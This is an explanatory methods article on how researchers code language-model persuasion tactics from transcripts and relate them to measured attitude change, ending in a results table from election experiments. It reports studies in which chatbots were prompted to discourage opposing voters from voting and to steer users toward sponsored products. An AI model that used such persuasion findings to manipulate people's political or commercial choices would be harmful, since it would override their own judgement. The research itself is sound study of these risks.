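# Linking Model-Coded Persuasion Tactics to Measured Attitude Change

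## Persuasion experiments, transcripts and coded tactics

Researchers who study AI persuasion measure how much a conversation with a language model changes people's attitudes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to shift what someone thinks, feels or does in a direction chosen beforehand, and excludes studies that record no human response. Most experiments establish whether attitudes changed and by how much, while newer studies examine which parts of the conversation changed them. In these newer studies, a second language model reads the transcripts and marks the persuader's tactics, which are recognisable ways of arguing such as citing evidence, telling a story or appealing to fear. Researchers then compare the marked tactics with the attitude change. In the largest experiments, dense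 factual argument has changed attitudes more than psychological techniques have, though the strength of that evidence depends on the methods used to produce it.

### Anatomy of an experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through the paid-survey platform Prolific. Each participant passed a short writing test, received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with statements on it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in a few words. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a condition, such as a particular model with a particular prompt. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone else either read a single AI-written message or, far more often, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. Chats could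 run from two to ten turns, and participants could stop after two and still be paid. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

The persuasive effect is the mean attitude after a persuasive conversation minus the mean in the control group, in percentage points on the 0–100 scale. If participants who talked with the model average 61 and the control group averages 52, the effect is 9 points. Subtracting the control mean accounts for the drift that can occur when people answer the same question twice, even without persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

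In practice researchers estimate the effect with a regression that also uses the first rating:

Y = α + τT + βX + ε

Here Y is a participant's attitude afterwards, T is 1 for a persuasive conversation and 0 for the control, X is the attitude beforehand, ε is everything else, and the coefficient τ is the persuasive effect. Because of randomization, the difference in means is an unbiased estimate of τ even without X. Including X narrows the margin of error because people's attitudes beforehand explain much of the variation in their attitudes afterwards.

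Participants who quit can upset this balance. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants assigned to a condition left before giving a final rating, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analyses with each missing final rating set equal to the participant's first one.

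Other studies use different controls and outcome measures, which changes what an effect means. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had control participants chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so the comparison also removes any effect of chatting with an AI in itself. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed most control participants an unrelated video, measured agreement on a five-point scale, and reduced the answers to support or no support. Their models had an average effect of about 0.20 on immigration, meaning the share of supporters was about 20 percentage points higher than in the control group. This is not comparable to a 20-point shift on the 0–100 scale, because the binary measure counts every change that crosses the threshold for support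 equally, however small, and leaves out any change that doesn't cross it.

Some experiments measure behaviour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let participants choose an e-book. With a chatbot that promoted certain titles, 61.2 per cent picked a sponsored book, against 22.4 per cent with an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across 15 randomized conditions. A tactic that explains a shift in attitudes may therefore have little effect on whether people sign a petition or donate.

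### What the transcript adds

The average effect is measured for the whole conversation. In the 2025 experiments, the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 moved attitudes by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76, though the two are thought to be equal in scale. The later version was more persuasive, but the difference could have come from more facts, longer messages, a warmer tone or a better sense of what to answer first, because each participant received all of these at once. Participants can receive a lot of material in each reply. In the 2026 experiments, the AI persuaders averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite competitive debaters.

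One participant's ratings also do not identify which content changed their attitude. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated conversations, was created in response to the complaint that a single end-point measurement makes it hard to tell which content had an effect. *Changing Views* (2019), a study of online debates, notes that an observer cannot directly infer which chain of arguments persuaded someone unless that person says so. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to explain any shift in attitude, but people are not always good judges of what changed their minds.

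The transcript records every message. To compare conversations, researchers must convert this text into coded features. A coded feature is the number or label that a coder, human or machine, assigns to a message or conversation for a given tactic. A model coder is a language model that assigns these features under written instructions.

In an invented example, a participant rates the statement that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre 35 out of 100, and writes that a charge would ruin the local shops. The persuader replies in four sentences, which a coder might mark as follows.

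| Sentence in the persuader's reply | Tactic | Fact-checkable claims |
|---|---|---|
| "You are right to care about the shops on your high street." | Acknowledging the participant's concern | 0 |
| "When a city of similar size brought in a charge, traffic fell by 18 per cent and shop takings rose." | Citing evidence | 2 |
| "Picture a nurse who gets home earlier because her bus no longer sits in a queue." | Storytelling | 0 |
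| "If nothing changes, children will go on breathing that air every school day." | Appeal to fear | 0 |

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could check against evidence, whether or not it is true. The second sentence contains two, one on traffic and one on takings, and both would still count if the persuader had invented the city. The information density of a conversation, which some papers call claim density, is the total number of such claims in the persuader's messages. Coders could disagree even on this short example. Another coder might count the last sentence as a claim, since the air could be measured, and a coder limited to one label per message would have to drop three of the four tactics.

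Researchers use models for this work because of its volume. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o processed 668,823 messages from the persuading models and extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims.

### Coding by hand and by word list

The idea of coding persuaders' words predates language models. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected more than 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. They paired each line of argument that won a delta with the failed one from the same discussion whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's, then looked for differences between the two.

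Tan and colleagues counted each reply's words, links, question marks and hedges such as "maybe", and scored its language using published lists that rate how pleasant or agitating words are. Length alone picked out the winning opening reply in about 60 per cent of pairs, and measures of how much a reply's wording overlapped with the original post raised that to about 65. Winning replies had more links and calmer language, and both differences remained when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter. They disclaimed any causal explanation and left out strategies of reasoning, which a word list cannot recognise. Other researchers studied such strategies in those years, and *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) lists earlier work on politeness, factuality, anecdote, testimony and statistics. *ARGUS* (2026) uses the same forum data to study storytelling.

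Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired online workers and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. Four research assistants drew up ten strategies, including logical appeal, emotional appeal, personal story and practical information on how to donate, based on theories of persuasion and a first reading of sample conversations. They practised until their labels agreed well beyond chance (a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), then labelled 300 of the 1,017 conversations sentence by sentence. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used three language models to label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns in the same set of conversations, with a scheme of 41 strategies.

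### Use, association and cause

Studies of coded tactics address three questions that readers, and sometimes researchers, confuse: which tactics the persuader used, whether using them predicts attitude change, and whether using them causes it. The donation dialogues show that answering one of these questions may not answer the next.

Wang and colleagues found that persuaders established the charity's credibility early in a conversation and explained the donation procedure late. Studying how persuaders use tactics requires transcripts and a reliable coder, but no outcome data.

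Of the ten strategies tested for an association with donating, only information about the procedure had a statistically significant positive one. This is weak evidence even of a correlation, because if no strategy were associated with donating, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time.

Causation is even harder to establish. Wang and colleagues suggested that clear instructions may make giving easier, but also that people who already meant to donate may have asked how to do it, in which case the instructions appeared in conversations that would have succeeded anyway.

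The same difficulty can make a tactic look harmful. Petrova and colleagues found appeals to guilt in 104 dialogues, of which 32.7 per cent ended in a donation, compared with 56.0 per cent of the dialogues without guilt. Guilt may put people off, or persuaders may use it when they sense a refusal coming. Researchers would have to control when persuaders use guilt to tell these explanations apart, because coding it more accurately would not be enough.

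### Where a tactic varies, and what experimenters randomize

An experimenter's control over a tactic depends on the level at which the tactic varies. The highest level is the assigned prompt. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each persuading model one of eight instructions, including to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, or only to be as persuasive as possible. Tactics also vary by model, since two models write differently under the same prompt, and experimenters can randomize which model each participant talks to. Chen and colleagues randomized both, assigning participants to one of several models and to a plain or an information-heavy prompt.

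Random assignment sets the model and the prompt, but conversations that share both still differ, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness and partly because participants write different things. Each turn also responds to the last, so a participant who asks for figures gets figures, and one who mentions a sick parent may get sympathy. The number of claims in a conversation therefore depends on both the persuader and the participant. When Hackenburg and colleagues related information density to attitudes, they first averaged both for each prompt, because they had randomized the prompts.

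Because participants help shape the conversation, the relationship between a tactic and attitude change can be confounded, meaning that something else influences both and produces a misleading association. For example, a curious participant might ask more questions, receive more facts in return, and be readier to change her mind whatever the answers were. An analysis across conversations would then attribute some of the effect of curiosity to the facts.

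A mediator is a step through which a treatment produces its effect. If a prompt leads the model to make more claims, and the claims change minds, the claims are the mediator between prompt and attitude. Adjusting for a confounder brings an estimate closer to the truth, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and the two can look identical in the data. Petrova and colleagues found that the tactic of getting people to act in line with their earlier commitments predicted donations, but it no longer did when they added the listener's mood and interest during the conversation to their statistical model. Mood may be a confounder, if people in a good mood drew out the tactic and also gave more, or a mediator, if the tactic improved their mood and the mood led them to give. The researchers left both readings open.

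Randomizing the prompt removes confounders of this kind, because participants' curiosity or mood cannot influence which prompt they get. But to credit a prompt's effect to one tactic, a researcher must assume that the prompt affects attitudes only through that tactic, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. An instruction to supply facts, for example, may also affect attitudes by lengthening the messages or changing their tone. Researchers can instead run an ablation, an experiment that removes or limits one tactic and measures how much of the persuasive effect is lost.

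## Turning transcripts into tactic variables

Researchers have to express a tactic as a number to relate it to attitude change or to check that an ablation removed it. Four kinds of measure are common. A presence flag is 1 if the tactic appears in the text and 0 if not. An intensity rating grades how heavily the text relies on the tactic, for instance from 0 to 100. A count is the number of times the tactic occurs. A word-list measure counts words from a fixed list, as Tan and colleagues did with hedges on Reddit.

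Word lists are cheap to apply and produce the same counts for every researcher, but they ignore context. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how often persuaders used hedges, boosters (words such as "very") and maximizers (words such as "completely"). "I completely understand your worry" and "that is completely false" each contain one maximizer, though a persuader would use the first to console a participant and the second to contradict her. A model coder can tell them apart, but its judgements may change with the wording of its instructions.

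### One message, three scores

The choice of measure can decide which of two messages counts as more factual. Suppose a participant who fears that a congestion charge will ruin local shops receives this invented reply: "A baker I heard about dreaded the charge. She lay awake picturing an empty shop and a letter from the bank. Then the lorries went and people began to linger at her window. Traffic in her city fell by 18 per cent, buses ran six minutes faster and takings on her street rose by 9 per cent. She sleeps now." Another participant with the same worry receives a shorter one: "In a city with a charge, traffic fell by 18 per cent and shop takings rose by 9 per cent."

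| Measure of evidence | Baker's story (60 words) | Short reply (20 words) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence flag | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Intensity rating (0, 0.5 or 1) | 0.5 | 1 | Short reply |
| Count of fact-checkable claims | 3 | 2 | Baker's story |
| Claims per 100 words | 5 | 10 | Short reply |

A coder might rate the baker's story 0.5 for intensity because only one of its five sentences gives evidence, while the short reply contains only evidence. If the story changed more minds, a researcher who counted claims would conclude that evidence goes with persuasion, and a researcher who rated intensity would conclude the opposite. Flags would show no difference between the two messages. The last row divides the count in the row above it by length, which reverses the order of the messages.

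Researchers must also decide whether to code each message or the whole conversation. Suppose each of a model's messages has a 20 per cent chance of containing a story. A conversation with three messages from the model will contain at least one story 49 per cent of the time, and a conversation with eight will contain one 83 per cent of the time. If researchers code only whether a conversation contains a story, participants who talk for longer, perhaps because the issue already interests them, will appear to receive more storytelling. Coding the share of messages that contain a story avoids this, since the expected share is 20 per cent at any length.

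### Counting claims

In the largest experiments, claims were counted one message at a time. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o each message from a persuading model and instructed it to list every fact-checkable claim, leaving out very obvious statements and common knowledge. Each claim had to make sense out of context, so GPT-4o had to include the country, dates, source and any qualification from the surrounding text, and avoid phrases such as "the proposal". If a message contained no claims, GPT-4o returned an empty list. The total number of claims in a conversation is its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim.

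GPT-4o found about 0.7 claims per message on average, so at least 30 per cent of messages had none. The count depends on debatable rules. "Smoking causes cancer" is checkable, but a coder following the instructions would probably drop it as common knowledge. The instructions do not specify where one claim ends and the next begins, so a sentence about falling traffic and rising takings could count once or twice. GPT-4o coded each message separately, so a statistic repeated three turns later would presumably count again.

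To validate GPT-4o's claim counts, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages. The average of the fact-checkers' counts for each message correlated with GPT-4o's count at r = 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90). One fact-checker's counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.93 and the other's at 0.69, while the two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78. GPT-4o's counts therefore correlated more strongly with one fact-checker's than the two fact-checkers' counts did with each other, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about what counts as a claim.

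The figure of 0.87 is good, but it is based on 198 messages that all came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in one of the three studies. The experiments used 19 models, some of them far smaller, and nobody checked the counts on text from the others. If GPT-4o detects claims more easily in some models' prose than in others', comparisons of information density between models will be inaccurate.

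The correlation would also probably be lower in a random sample of messages. The researchers chose messages so that the number of claims was spread evenly from 0 to 10, which let them test the coder on claim-heavy messages that a random sample would mostly miss. But a miscount of one claim matters much more among ordinary messages, which average 0.7 claims, than across that wider range. Analyses of whole conversations are somewhat less affected, because chance errors in separate messages partly cancel out when added together.

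A high correlation between GPT-4o's claim counts and a person's does not rule out GPT-4o consistently counting too many or too few. If GPT-4o counted exactly half as many claims as a person in every message, the correlation would be 1, but any estimate of the persuasion gained per claim would be twice as large as it should be.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used the same two stages, extracting claims and then verifying them by web search, but applied them to human persuaders as well as AI. This makes coding harder because the coder must treat a debater's short, hurried reply and a model's long, polished one alike. A coder that spotted "a 2019 review found" more readily than "I read somewhere that" would exaggerate the gap between AI and humans. The 2025 validation cannot rule out this bias because it included no messages written by people.

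In those experiments, AI persuaders made about 37 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the elite debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. Because the range was so wide, the researchers used the logarithm of the number of claims when they related it to attitudes. On a log scale, going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, which suits the idea that the thirtieth claim adds less than the third. The main 2025 analysis used the raw count, which assumes that every claim adds the same amount.

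Taking logs can change which of two conditions has more claims on average, even though it never changes which of two conversations has more. Suppose one condition has two conversations, with 1 and 25 claims, and another has two with 10 claims each. The first condition has the higher raw average (13 versus 10), but the second has the higher average natural log (2.3 versus 1.6). The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers who use logs must drop conversations without claims or adjust the count, usually by adding 1.

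### Rating 27 strategies

A claim count measures a single tactic. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to cover the whole range of tactics in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Their chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 independently rated how much the persuader used each of 27 strategies in each conversation, with scores of 0, 0.5 or 1.

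Sixteen of the strategies came from suggestions by OpenAI's o1 model and fifteen from earlier research by Hewitt and colleagues, with four on both lists. Each has a short definition. For example, "Evidence & facts" means supporting a position with credible data, verifiable facts and localized information. Other strategies include building rapport, stimulating anger, being pushy, and explicitly telling people how to vote.

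| | Claim count | Strategy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
| What the coder looks for | Fact-checkable claims, excluding common knowledge | 27 strategies with written definitions |
| Scale | Count with no upper limit | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Unit coded | Message, then added up by conversation | Whole conversation |
| Coder | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 |
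| Check on the coding | Two professional fact-checkers, 198 messages | A second model's independent ratings |

The ratings let researchers compare facts with anger or storytelling on one scale, which a claim count cannot do. But they lose detail about each strategy. For example, a conversation with 8 claims and one with 40 could both score 1 for evidence. Using two models as coders helps catch errors specific to one model, but both may misread a passage in the same way when a person would read it correctly.

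Some of the definitions overlap. Storytelling is defined to include hypothetical scenarios, but "relatable hypotheticals" is also its own strategy. When one sentence raises two scores, the effects of the two strategies will be hard to separate.

Lin and colleagues dealt with one overlap by formula. An advertisement that attacks one candidate and praises the other is a contrast, but it would also score on "highlight opposition negatives" and "highlight own side positives". The researchers therefore computed the contrast from the two other ratings. If N is the rating for negatives and P for positives, the rule amounts to:

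C = min(N, P), then N − C and P − C

A conversation rated 1 for both negatives and positives becomes a pure contrast, with C = 1, N = 0 and P = 0. A conversation rated 0.5 for negatives and 1 for positives becomes C = 0.5, N = 0 and P = 0.5. When N is 1 and P is 0.5, the published rule changes P to 1. This looks like a misprint, because the pattern in the other cases would make P 0.

The experiments provide a partial test of the ratings. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to avoid specific facts, and the coders found less use of evidence in those conversations, as expected. They also found fewer thought-provoking questions and fewer counter-arguments raised in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. GPT-4o rated 1,000 random conversations from 0 to 100 on each strategy that the persuading models could have been prompted to use,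 and the prompted strategy received the highest average score in each case. The researchers had no human ratings for comparison, warned that using one AI to evaluate another risks circularity, and advised readers to treat the estimates with caution.

### Length

A 300-word reply is likely to contain more claims, empathy and stories than a 50-word reply, so most counts and flags rise with length. Tan and colleagues found that length alone also predicted successful persuasion on Reddit. A tactic can therefore appear to persuade merely because it is more common in long messages.

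Dividing tactic counts by the number of words adjusts for length but changes what the variable measures. In one condition of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI persuader to roughly the reply length and writing speed of elite debaters, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Multiplying the average reply length by the average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words from the unrestricted AI and 350 from the restricted one, so the unrestricted AI made about 2 claims per 100 words and the restricted AI about 3.4.

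The restricted AI was also less persuasive. The more informative AI persuaded more if informativeness is measured by total claims, but less if it is measured by claims per 100 words.

The total number of claims measures how much information reached the participant, while claims per 100 words measures a style of writing. If people change their minds because of the facts they receive, the total is the better measure, since a terse reply with one statistic has a high rate but gives the participant little information. However, the total cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of text length.

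A researcher can instead keep the total number of claims and add the number of words to the same statistical model, which then compares conversations of similar length that contain different numbers of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were. This is better evidence that facts persuade than either the ratio or the total gives alone, but claims and words usually rise together, so the comparison depends on the conversations where they don't.

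### Personalization and replies to objections

Personalization is hard to code because it depends on what the persuader knew, which the transcript may not show. A coder who sees only the text cannot tell whether a paragraph about pensions sent to a 68-year-old woman was tailored to her age or is what the model writes to everyone. Lin and colleagues define the strategy partly by voter-specific details such as name, location and concerns, which are visible when the persuader mentions them. But their chatbots also received each participant's preference between the candidates on a 0–100 scale. A chatbot that used a softer tone with someone at 45 than with someone at 5 would be personalizing without mentioning any such detail.

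Coders can also see personalization where there was none. Any chatbot responds to what the participant types, so a reply like "you are right to care about the shops on your high street" sounds tailored even if the model had no information about the participant beyond her last message.

In some conditions of the 2025 experiments, personal data could change which reply a participant saw without appearing in the reply. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of 12 or 20 candidate replies would persuade the participant most, and the system sent the top-scoring one. In a random half of these conversations, the reward model also received details such as the participant's age, gender, party, ideology and trust in AI. The researchers did not need to detect personalization in the text, because they had assigned it at random and could compare the groups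 directly.

The personalization label can also overlap with others. In the Polish experiment, when Lin and colleagues withheld personal information from the chatbot, its scores changed for storytelling, empathic listening, relatable hypotheticals and rapport as well as for personalization. A model given personal information may use it to choose a story, which a coder will then label as storytelling.

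Replies to objections are easy to recognise but make a poor variable. Lin and colleagues left "address objections" out of their scheme because a persuader can only answer objections that the participant raises, and people who raise many objections are probably harder to persuade. The score would measure the participant's resistance as much as the persuader's tactics. Lin and colleagues kept the strategy of answering objections in advance, which the persuader can choose freely.

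### Asking the participant

Participants can provide a measure that needs no coder. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people after each conversation to rate their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. They did this in case GPT-4o and the human fact-checkers shared a bias, such as a tendency to find more claims in a certain style of writing. Their analyses of information density gave substantively the same results when they used this rating instead of the claim count.

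The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring. But participants give the rating after the conversation, and those who have just changed their minds may infer that they must have learned something. The 2026 fundraising experiment supports this concern. Participants rated their persuader on 14 items covering seven possible reasons to donate, including emotion, anticipated regret and facts about the charity's impact. The AI was told to focus on impact, yet it scored higher than professional canvassers on all 14 items. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

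Participants' ratings do vary somewhat with how the AI converses, though. When the researchers restricted the AI's replies to human length and speed, participants' sense of having learned fell by about 12 points and their sense of being understood fell by about 7, while their rating of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5.

### Rare tactics, universal tactics and use without effect

A tactic has to vary across conversations before a researcher can relate it to attitude change. If a coder flags appeals to guilt in 10 conversations out of 1,000, and attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference in average attitude between conversations with and without guilt appeals has a standard error of about 8 points. That would hide almost any realistic effect. If guilt appeals appeared in half the conversations, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. Long lists of tactics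 make this problem worse because each added label tends to be rarer than the last.

A tactic that appears in nearly every reply is uninformative. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how often models use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. Starting from 40 Reddit questions on topics such as politics, marketing and mental health, they simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users played by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then marked which of 40 techniques each reply contained. Of 7,657 replies from models without instructions to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one. A flag for "uses persuasion" would therefore be 1 for almost every reply, and could not help explain why attitudes changed more in some conversations than in others.

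Individual techniques varied more. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9 per cent of replies and framing in 34.3 per cent, while five of the 40 techniques never appeared. Encouragement appeared in 19.6 per cent of replies overall but in 53.1 per cent of replies in conversations about mental health, so a researcher who pooled topics could mistake a difference between topics for an effect of encouragement.

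Rare techniques are also harder to code reliably. Two expert annotators labelled 53 of the models' replies, and Poungpeth and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.85 pooled over all labels, but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, however rare.

The audit also found logical appeal in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies but in only 22.6 per cent of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why models persuade so well. They cannot test this with their data because the users were simulated and had no attitudes to measure. The percentages would have been the same whatever effect logical appeals have on people.

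## Relating coded tactics to attitude change across conversations

Once every conversation has a tactic score, researchers can test whether attitudes changed more when the persuader used a tactic more. The simplest method is to tabulate success rates. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, paired each of 3,016 ChangeMyView replies that had directly won a delta for changing someone's view with a reply to the same post that had not. GPT-5.1 marked whether each reply used logical argument, emotional appeal or credibility (personal experience, expertise or a cited authority). Eight other models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

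| Tactics in the reply | Share of replies | Changed the poster's view | Models judged it persuasive (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility alone | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotional appeal alone | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility and emotional appeal | Under 2% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Logical argument, alone or with one other tactic | 82.1% | About 49% | 50.1% (logical argument alone) |
| All three | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

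Because of the pairing, exactly half of the replies succeeded, so the rates show only which tactics did better or worse than 50 per cent. (The figure of about 49 per cent follows from this and the other rows.) The top rows are based on very few replies. The percentages imply that credibility alone worked in 4 of 13 replies, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13 to 58 per cent.

The models' judgements are a poor substitute for people's. Their agreement with the posters was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08 to 0.18), and they gave much less weight to emotional appeals than the posters did.

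Replies that use all three tactics are probably also longer, and length was the strongest predictor of success in Chen, Chen and Li's data. A regression can control for length. In conversation experiments, it can also control for each participant's starting attitude and the issue discussed.

### The regression

The basic analysis has one row of data per persuasive conversation:

after = a + b × before + c × tactic score + issue terms + error

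"After" and "before" are the participant's ratings on the 0–100 scale, reversed where necessary so that a higher number is always closer to the persuader's position. The constant a sets the overall level, and b measures how closely the final rating follows the first. The coefficient c is the difference in final attitude associated with one more unit of the tactic. The issue terms give each issue its own constant, and the error is the variation the other terms don't explain.

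In a randomized comparison with a control group, adjusting for the rating beforehand only narrows the margin of error. Here it also corrects the estimate, because nobody randomized the tactic score. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew each participant's starting preference, and would naturally write differently to an opponent than to a supporter. Opponents end up with lower ratings than supporters, whatever the chatbot writes. Without "before" in the equation, any tactic that chatbots use more with opponents would appear to lower attitudes.

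Some researchers instead use the change in attitude as the outcome and drop "before" from the right-hand side, which fixes b at 1. But people who give extreme first ratings tend to give milder second ones. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that participants who began at 100 on likelihood of voting were slightly below it afterwards, and pointed out that someone at 100 can only go down. If "before" stays on the right-hand side, c is the same as in the equation above, even with change as the outcome.

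The regression includes a constant for each issue because some opinions are easier to change than others. If models make more claims about obscure policies, and people change their minds about those policies more readily, an analysis that pools the issues will overstate the effect of the claims. With these constants, the regression compares only conversations about the same issue.

Ordinary standard errors assume that each conversation is a separate piece of evidence. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 participants had more than 91,000 conversations on 707 issues, as Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, note. An easily persuaded participant who took part twice would shift both times, and a news story about one issue could affect every conversation about it. Researchers therefore use grouped errors (usually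 called clustered errors), which allow the errors within a person or an issue to be related. If a tactic's score hardly varies within a group, the variance of c grows by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per group and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. The 2025 experiments had about 129 conversations per issue, so even a correlation of 0.02 would make the factor about 3.6 and the standard error nearly twice as large. Issue terms remove the correlation caused by shifts that affect all conversations on an issue equally, but not the correlation caused by a tactic working better on some issues than on others.

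If the tactic score is a count of fact-checkable claims, c is in points per additional claim. When c is 0.1, a conversation with 30 claims is predicted to end 2 points higher than one with 10, given the same issue and starting attitude. If the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, c is the predicted difference between a conversation without the tactic and one where it is prominent. To compare tactics measured in different units, researchers often standardize the scores, which puts c in points per standard deviation. On all of these scales, c describes a difference between conversations, and it is the effect of adding a claim only if conversations with more claims are otherwise the same as those with fewer.

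### Many tactics at once

When researchers study many tactics, they add a term for each to the model, but the separate effects are hard to estimate if the tactics usually appear together. Suppose coders almost always give storytelling and relatable hypotheticals the same score, and conversations with both end 4 points higher than conversations with neither. The data would fit about equally well if each tactic added 2 points or if one added 6 and the other subtracted 2. Replacing a handful of participants could shift the estimates from one split to the other, though the total would barely change.

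The variance inflation factor measures this problem. For two tactics with correlation r, it is 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.95 it is about 10, which makes the standard errors roughly three times as large as they would be if the tactics were uncorrelated. Among the 27 strategies that Lin and colleagues coded, the highest correlation was 0.57 and the highest inflation factor was 2.67, so the correlations made standard errors at most about 1.6 times as large, which is tolerable.

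Testing many tactics can also produce chance findings. When no tactic has a real association with attitude change, the risk of at least one false positive rises from about 40 per cent with ten tests, as in the donation dialogues, to 75 per cent with 27. Dividing the significance threshold by 27 prevents most false positives but also hides many real associations. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Chen, Chen and Li did this for nine features of the text. Bullet points and numbered lists had a similar positive association with persuasion for people and for models (odds ratios of 1.06 and 1.05, where 1 means no association). Only the result for models, which was based on eight times as many judgements, was significant after this correction, though the result for people narrowly missed.

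Lin and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that minimize:

sum of squared errors + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₖ|)

The lasso penalizes each coefficient for its size, so a coefficient stays above or below zero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the tactics are standardized and uncorrelated, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.5, a coefficient of 2.0 becomes 1.5, one of −0.9 becomes −0.4, and one of 0.3 becomes 0 and drops out. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fit the model on nine, test its predictions on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

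The lasso produces a short list of tactics that predict attitude change, but it gives no p-value or margin of error for them. The penalty shrinks the remaining coefficients, so they are too close to zero on average. When two tactics are highly correlated, the lasso may keep one and drop the other by chance. It also does not correct for differences between participants that affect both the tactic and the outcome.

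A coefficient of zero is also weak evidence that a tactic doesn't work, particularly if the tactic is rare. Suppose two tactics each add 10 points when used, but one appears in half of conversations and the other in 1 per cent. Their standardized coefficients would be 5 and 1, because the rare tactic's score hardly varies. The lasso would remove the rare tactic first.

### The election experiments

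Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment in late August and early September 2024. The 2,306 participants rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), then wrote about either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which had web search and argued for a randomly chosen candidate. The researchers prompted it to be respectful and fact-based, and to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

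The Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs had 501 participants, and its control group talked with a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. The Canadian and Polish experiments took place around the 2025 elections and randomized both the candidate and the underlying model. Effect sizes did not differ significantly between models.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
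|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Pro-Trump against pro-Harris | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre against pro-Carney | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki against pro-Trzaskowski | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | For legalization against control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, people in between | 193 | For against opposed to legalization | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
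| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | Opposed to legalization against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

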